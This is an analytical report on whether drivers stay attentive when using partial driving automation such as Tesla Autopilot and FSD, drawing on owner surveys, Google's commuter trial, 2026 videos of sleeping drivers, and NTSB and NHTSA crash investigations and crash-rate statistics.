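Surveys can show whether the relaxed habits described in the interviews extend beyond a group of enthusiasts. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reported on regular users of Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The journal version, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), reports a sample of 604 people, about 200 per system.

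Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The sample included 202 Autopilot users, so the true figure for similar owners could plausibly be between 35% and 49%. Users in all three groups said they were more likely to do things such as eat or text when the automation was on.

A driver who says they are comfortable with the idea might still watch the road out of habit. But that answer is close to a direct statement of over-trust, because none of these systems can drive safely without supervision. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that Autopilot's errors had taught nearly everyone its limits.

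Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, said that many drivers had had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. These surprises evidently didn't stop a large minority from feeling that the car could manage by itself. The survey didn't count how many surprises each person had, so it can't show whether people who had more of them trusted the system less.

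The differences between the three groups are hard to interpret. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. ProPILOT requires hands on the wheel and keeps its lane centring on when the driver steers, so the driver and the system share the work. IIHS thinks that design and marketing probably contributed to the gap. The owners also differed in age, as most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. The survey did not measure how often each system made mistakes. ProPILOT users may have trusted their system less because it was less capable, because it kept them involved, or because they were more cautious people.

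More reminders don't seem to explain the lower trust among ProPILOT users, since many of them had never received one, possibly because they kept their hands on the wheel. By contrast, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not come back on, although some had confused a brief suspension with a lockout.

*Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reports more reassuring results from an online questionnaire with 1,137 usable responses. About 640 people answered the questions on supervision. Of these, 88% agreed that they monitored the car's performance most of the time and 5% disagreed, with an average agreement of 4.34 out of 5.

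"Most of the time" is an easy standard to meet. A driver can meet it by watching the road for 54 minutes of an hour-long highway trip, yet at 60 mph the car travels six miles while the driver is doing something else. On a stricter question in the same survey, 79% said they always watched the road when driving by hand, but only 62% said so with the automation on. Reported texting also rose, from an average of 1.64 to 1.96 on a five-point scale, although most people still said they did it seldom or never.

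The researchers recruited respondents at Dutch Tesla charging stations, through Tesla clubs and car forums, and among employees of Toyota's European branch. Thirty-five percent of those who named their car's make drove a Tesla. Some respondents may not have had Level 2 automation, because the survey accepted people whose cars had lane-departure warning and adaptive cruise control but no steering assistance. Those drivers would have had to watch the road to steer.

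Eight people said they never monitored the road with the automation on, and seven reported sleeping at least occasionally. Three of the seven said they always slept, which can't be literally true. With so few cases, a few joke answers or misclicks could account for much of the total. But if even 1% of users sometimes slept, that would be a serious danger across a fleet of millions of cars.

In the questionnaire, drivers who trusted the car more were only slightly more likely to do other things while using it. The correlation was 0.21, so differences in one accounted for about 4% of the differences in the other. Monitoring was so weakly related to the trust questions that Nordhoff and colleagues left it out of their measure of trust. These results support treating trust and attention separately, and they count somewhat against the hypothesis that errors keep drivers attentive by lowering their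 trust. However, nearly everyone in the survey trusted their car, which makes any effect of trust harder to detect.

### Google's commuters

Google's October 2015 report on its self-driving cars describes a trial in which people supervised a car that rarely seemed to need their help. In autumn 2012, the company lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the highway part of their commutes. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras in the car were recording them.

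They enjoyed the commute more, but soon stopped watching the road, though they had promised to. One turned around at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, which grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that the footage also showed people napping and putting on makeup. Google dropped driver-supervised automation and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

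Google's trial weakens the objection that the drivers in the MIT study behaved well because they were being filmed. Google's employees also knew about the cameras, and some still behaved badly within weeks. However, people may worry less about being filmed by an employer running a friendly experiment than by university researchers.

The trial also fits the prediction that attention falls as errors become rare. Google concluded that people trust technology very quickly once they see it working. But the company didn't report how many volunteers misbehaved or how often they had to intervene, and it didn't test a less reliable version of the car for comparison. It was also explaining a business decision to build something more ambitious. The trial is good evidence that instructions, signed promises and cameras can fail even when used together, but it is only suggestive about the effect of reliability.

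A month may also be too short to see the full effect. If a system errs once every 1,000 miles, someone who commutes 40 miles a day would go about five working weeks between errors, which is longer than Mueller's trial.

### Reports of sleeping drivers in 2026

Some recent reports about FSD concern drivers who seem to be asleep. On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News report. NBC had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*.

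Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA knew about such videos and whether it had examined how well Tesla's safeguards work when something interferes with them. He wanted the agency to make sure manufacturers prevent foreseeable misuse.

A video usually can't show which system was on, or whether the person was asleep. Some people may have staged the scene, as Nordhoff and colleagues suggested about earlier clips. But if the driver is asleep and the car stays in its lane for long, some automation is almost certainly on.

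Darth Sahara (2026), in *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом*, a Russian technology site's account of the NBC report, adds that there had been 13 citations in California. It also mentions an owner who sleeps at the wheel and says the system has got better. The imperfection hypothesis would predict that reason, though one person's explanation may be an excuse for something he would have done anyway.

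On 13 October, a Tesla hit a patrol car in Fairfield, California. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reported that the driver, a 22-year-old man from Sacramento, told authorities he had fallen asleep while the car was in self-driving mode. His claim that FSD was on was unconfirmed, and he had an obvious reason to put some of the blame on the software. Data from the car should be able to show whether it was on.

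Even if the data confirm his account, they won't show why he fell asleep. He may have grown complacent because the car drove well, or he may have been exhausted before he set off and switched the system on for that reason, as some of the interviewees did with Autopilot.

Drivers can also defeat the car's monitoring. Some of the people Nordhoff interviewed admitted to doing so deliberately, and Mueller and colleagues found that some regular users had tried. These drivers knew they were supposed to pay attention, so better education about the system's limits would do little for them, and a reminder they have learned to defeat can't bring their attention back.

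### Why the videos don't give a rate

The number of videos depends on three things:

videos found = miles driven × sleeping episodes per mile × chance that someone films an episode and NBC finds it

NBC's collection includes 17 videos from 2026, but the share of episodes it captured is unknown. If it captured one in 10, the videos would represent 170 episodes, and if it captured one in 1,000, they would represent 17,000. The videos show that Tesla's safeguards sometimes fail to keep a driver awake, but not whether this happens on one trip in ten thousand or one in ten million.

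There were 17 videos in a little over eight months, compared with 26 in all the years before. This rise is also hard to interpret, because once sleeping Tesla drivers become news, more people will film them and post the videos. Recent posts are also easier for journalists to find than old ones, which their owners may have deleted.

The videos also can't show that automation makes people more likely to fall asleep. A driver who nods off while steering by hand usually wakes up or crashes within seconds, so other people rarely have time to film it. If such an episode lasted three seconds and one with automation lasted 10 minutes, another motorist would have 200 times as long to notice the second driver. Most videos would therefore show automated cars even if drivers fell asleep equally often with and without automation.

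### Three changes at the same time

FSD has gained users, its software has improved, and Tesla has reportedly relaxed its reminders. In *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, Fadilpasic (2026) reported Musk's claim that version 14.3.3 "nags" drivers less. Musk's claim isn't a measurement of how the reminders changed, but it is consistent with what drivers report. According to CNA, many say the systems let them take their hands off the wheel for long periods.

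Any of these changes could produce more videos:

- **More users.** Since January, Americans who want a new Tesla that steers itself have had to get FSD. If twice as many people use it and each behaves as before, there will be about twice as many sleeping drivers to film.
- **Weaker reminders.** The same number of people may fall asleep, but each may sleep for longer before the car wakes them. Longer episodes are easier to film.
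- **Better software.** People may trust FSD more and let themselves doze off. A more reliable car can also carry a sleeping driver further before anything goes wrong, which makes episodes longer even if nobody's trust has changed.

Only part of the last explanation involves the imperfection hypothesis. Dividing the number of episodes by the miles driven on FSD would remove the effect of having more users, but it wouldn't separate the effect of better software from that of weaker reminders, especially if both arrive in the same update.

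Tesla could separate them with a staggered, randomized update, which the Volvo trial lacked. Many of its cars have a cabin camera, so it could count how many times per 1,000 miles drivers close their eyes for more than a few seconds. It should use the same test in every version, regardless of when the car issues a reminder. The comparison should include all the owners who received each version, even those who stopped using FSD, and report motorway and city miles separately. Otherwise the comparison would have the same problems as the interviews, in which tired drivers chose one system and alert drivers chose the other.

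## What crash investigations add

Crash investigations cover drives that the car failed to handle, unlike those in the videos of sleeping drivers. Data from the car often show what the driver did in the last few seconds before the crash. The investigations show that some drivers stop supervising Autopilot for dangerously long periods. One also describes a driver who knew about a particular error, had corrected it before, and apparently died when it happened again.

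The most detailed accounts of Autopilot crashes come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents to find their causes but doesn't assign blame or regulate carmakers.

### Williston: hands detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across the highway. His Model S went under the trailer, killing him. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's data.

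Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The car warned him seven times to hold the wheel. Six of those warnings escalated to a chime, but none reached the second, louder chime. He seems to have touched the wheel mainly to clear the warnings, as the drivers in Mueller's study later did. On that version of the software, the first warning could take up to five minutes to appear at highway speed.

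Brown last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the set speed. A driver with nothing to adjust may still be watching the road, so this doesn't show how long he was inattentive. The last few seconds are better evidence of inattention. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, and NHTSA estimated that the trailer should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, but he didn't brake or steer.

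The board concluded that Brown's pattern of use showed over-reliance on the automation and a poor understanding of its limits. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". But it couldn't determine why he was inattentive. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or computer, though damage made the tests of his phone and one laptop inconclusive. These findings are compatible if over-reliance explains why he felt able to stop watching, and the unknown reason is what he was doing instead. That explanation is still an inference from how he used the car, since investigators couldn't ask him.

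Autopilot couldn't reliably detect crossing traffic, and Tesla's manual said Autosteer was for limited-access roads, which this highway wasn't. The same type of crash killed another Autopilot user in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In another, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y fatally hit a turning tractor-trailer. NHTSA said an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time.

### Mountain View: an error the driver knew about

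The crash most relevant to the imperfection hypothesis happened on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California. A 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a Model X when Autopilot steered it into the *gore*, the triangle of pavement between a highway and an exit ramp. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives the sequence:

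- **About 6 seconds before impact:** Autosteer turned left towards the gore, 560 feet from the barrier at its far end. The car stopped detecting the driver's hands at about the same time.
- **3.9 seconds before:** the car was in the middle of the gore. It no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began speeding up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set.
- **Impact:** the car hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at 71 mph. The driver hadn't braked or steered, and the car hadn't warned him.

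A game was open on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with playing online, but the logs can't show whether he was holding it. The car had given him two visual warnings and one audible one earlier in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands had repeatedly been off the wheel for more than 10 seconds. In those conditions, the software allowed up to three minutes with hands off the wheel before a warning, about 30 times as long as the crash sequence. The car detected his hands more than half the time in the last minute before the crash, so he would have passed a fairly strict hands-on-wheel test.

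The driver had experienced this steering error before the crash. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had steered towards the gore many times. In 15 days of data from his morning commutes, investigators found two similar incidents, on 27 February and 19 March. The data had no GPS positions, so the investigators inferred the location from his routine. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median "again this morning".

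The early steps of the hypothesis all seem to have happened here. Autopilot made an error, the driver noticed it, and he knew where it was likely to recur. But the phone logs show that on each of the next three days the game was active during his commute while Autopilot was on, and he missed the error on the fourth day.

The car had only two incidents in 15 days, so it probably got past the gore without trouble on most mornings. When an error is intermittent, a driver can look away many times without harm. Knowing where the error happens is also little use to a driver too absorbed in a game to notice he has reached the place.

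This crash shows that experiencing a serious error at a known place, even four days earlier, doesn't always keep a driver attentive. One case can't refute a claim about most drivers, and the MIT recordings contain thousands of takeovers in which the driver anticipated trouble. But if this man had been in the MIT study, the annotators would have seen two takeovers that ended well before the crash.

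The NTSB included both Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond in its probable cause. It attributed his failure to distraction, probably by the game, and to over-reliance on Autopilot, and said that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency". It also found that he would probably have survived if the state had repaired the crash cushion, so the severity of a crash is a poor guide to how inattentive the driver was.

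The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named over-reliance as a cause in all four Autopilot crashes it investigated between 2016 and 2019. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, the car ahead of a Tesla changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla sped up and hit the truck at 31 mph. The NTSB attributed the crash to inattention as well as over-reliance. But Victor and colleagues staged almost the same situation on a test track, and some drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle.

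### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA's investigation EA22-002 covered far more crashes in less detail. The agency had opened an earlier phase in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. People often quote that total as a count of Autopilot failures, but NHTSA sorted the crashes as follows:

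| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car lost traction, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 |
| FSD Beta was in use | 75 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| There wasn't enough information | 131 |
| Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on | 81 |
| Other | 37 |

The 211 frontal crashes, 13 of them fatal, are the most informative about attention. NHTSA examined 143 of them closely, and in 109 it could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those 109 crashes (54%), including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

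Five seconds is normally enough time to stop. At 75 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 430 feet to stop. A car travelling at a steady 75 mph covers that distance in 3.9 seconds. Some of the 42 crashes in which the hazard was visible for two to five seconds were therefore avoidable too, and braking would have made others less severe.

NHTSA could also determine how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The agency doesn't report how many of these drivers had five seconds' notice. But if the 135 incidents were among the 143 crashes it examined closely, then in at least 27 crashes the driver had that much notice and still braked only in the last second or not at all.

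This is strong evidence that these drivers weren't supervising effectively, but weaker evidence about where they were looking, because a braking record doesn't track the driver's eyes. In the crashes where drivers accidentally switched off Autosteer, they may instead have been watching the road but not expecting to steer, because they thought it was still on. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override, which left little time to notice the mistake.

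NHTSA found crashes with late or no evasive action across every version of Tesla's hardware. This suggests that the problem wasn't limited to systems later and more capable than the first generation, which most of the cars in the MIT study had. The finding doesn't show whether the problem became more or less common as Autopilot improved, because the agency doesn't give a crash rate for each version.

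### The recall and Tesla's position

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It blamed the misuse on a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what the system could do. The December 2023 recall was meant to prevent such misuse.

Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis but accepted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls may in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. It has also repeatedly changed the warnings after crashes. After Williston it shortened the time before the first warning and added a temporary lockout, and after Mountain View it shortened the time again. By 2020, however, Tesla was the only one of six carmakers that hadn't formally answered the NTSB's 2017 recommendation to find a better way of sensing whether drivers are engaged.

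NHTSA's crash analysis predates the recall, so it can't show whether the recall worked. The agency is examining that question in a follow-up inquiry, which The Washington Times (2024) reported when EA22-002 closed. A fall in crashes wouldn't be enough to show success, because drivers annoyed by the new alerts might use Autopilot less. A better test would be whether drivers responded late to visible hazards less often per mile driven on Autopilot, on the same kinds of road.

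### FSD in glare, fog and dust

A newer investigation, EA26002, concerns what FSD can detect and whether it warns the driver when detection fails. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it from a preliminary inquiry to a more intensive investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving*. Reuters also reports that a separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD.

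EA26002 is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras. Its software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them. In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software missed the problem or didn't alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla itself concluded that an update it began developing in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes.

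The alleged defect is therefore in the car's perception and warnings, not in how it keeps drivers attentive, though the two are connected. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, says the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in. Even a watchful driver can't always tell what a camera is detecting. At Mountain View, the low sun was at most uncomfortable for the human eye, and the NTSB couldn't determine whether it had affected Autopilot's camera.

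If a car drives normally through glare while its cameras are failing, the driver sees no error to learn from until the car misses something.

### Why crash files can't show how common inattention is

A driver who played the same phone game on the same road and arrived safely would not appear in the NTSB's or NHTSA's files, so the files are weak evidence about drivers in general.

Suppose that 80% of drivers who crash on Autopilot were inattentive at the time. If inattention multiplies the risk of a crash by *r*, the share of all Autopilot driving in which people are inattentive is

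0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*r*).

If inattention makes a crash 10 times as likely, drivers are inattentive 29% of the time. If it makes a crash 100 times as likely, the figure is 4%, and at 1,000 times it is 0.4%. The crash files are consistent with all three estimates, and nobody has measured how much inattention raises the risk of a crash with Autopilot.

The drivers in crash files may also be unusual, since people who take more risks are probably overrepresented in any collection of crashes. Brown had eight speeding violations in about five years, although that doesn't explain why he missed the truck.

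The MIT recordings have the opposite bias from NHTSA's frontal crashes, which contain only failures. The recordings contain almost only successes, because a driver who takes over has usually noticed a reason to. Both sets of data can be accurate. Even on the most favourable assumptions, the MIT data cannot rule out a rate as high as about one late response per 27,000 miles. If two million cars each covered 3,000 miles a year on Autopilot, their drivers would respond late about 220,000 times a year at that rate. If only one in 1,000 of those late responses led to a crash, there would be 220 crashes a year, more than NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes over more than five years. The mileage and the crash probability are invented, but they show that 21 cars can record no late responses even if drivers in a large fleet regularly respond too late to prevent deadly crashes.

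### Why miles per crash don't settle the question

An accurate crash rate would help, because it counts miles driven without a crash as well as crashes. Tesla publishes rates for driving with and without Autopilot technology. NHTSA says Tesla typically gives them as miles driven per *pyrotechnic deployment*, meaning a crash that sets off an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or similar device.

Tesla's automatic count leaves out most milder crashes, in which airbags don't deploy, and can miss severe ones if the car has no phone signal or the crash damages its antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not automatically reported to Tesla. A comparison of driving with and without Autopilot may still be valid if these gaps affect both equally. But if Tesla's count were compared with all police-reported crashes, a Tesla exactly as safe as the average car would appear more than five times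 as safe, because airbags deploy in only 18% of those crashes.

Tesla's better crash reporting could also make it look worse than its competitors, most of which rely on customers to report crashes. NHTSA considered this and concluded that Tesla's data collection didn't fully account for the difference in crash reports. Besides counting crashes, the agency looked at how long hazards had been visible and whether drivers could have avoided them.

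Road type is a more serious problem for the comparison with and without Autopilot. Suppose, for illustration, that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that Teslas crash once per 5 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 95% of Autopilot miles but only 40% of manual miles are on highways, the results are:

| | Share of miles on highways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
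| With Autopilot | 95% | 4.2 million |
| Without Autopilot | 40% | 1.5 million |

Autopilot would appear almost three times as safe even if it made no difference to safety. Comparing only highway miles would remove much but not all of this bias. Drivers in the MIT study took over before trouble arose in about nine out of ten tricky situations, so even on highways they drove many of the hardest stretches by hand.

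Independent recordings haven't resolved the matter either, since the two analyses of Virginia Tech's newcomers disagreed.

In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and miles driven with driver-assistance systems in a standard format. In 2020 the NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. In a July 2026 letter on FSD, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by vehicle model and by whether the driver was using FSD, Autopilot, cruise control alone or no automation. NHTSA also asked for the type of road in each crash, but not for the mileage on each type, so the answers wouldn't by themselves allow a fair comparison of crash rates.
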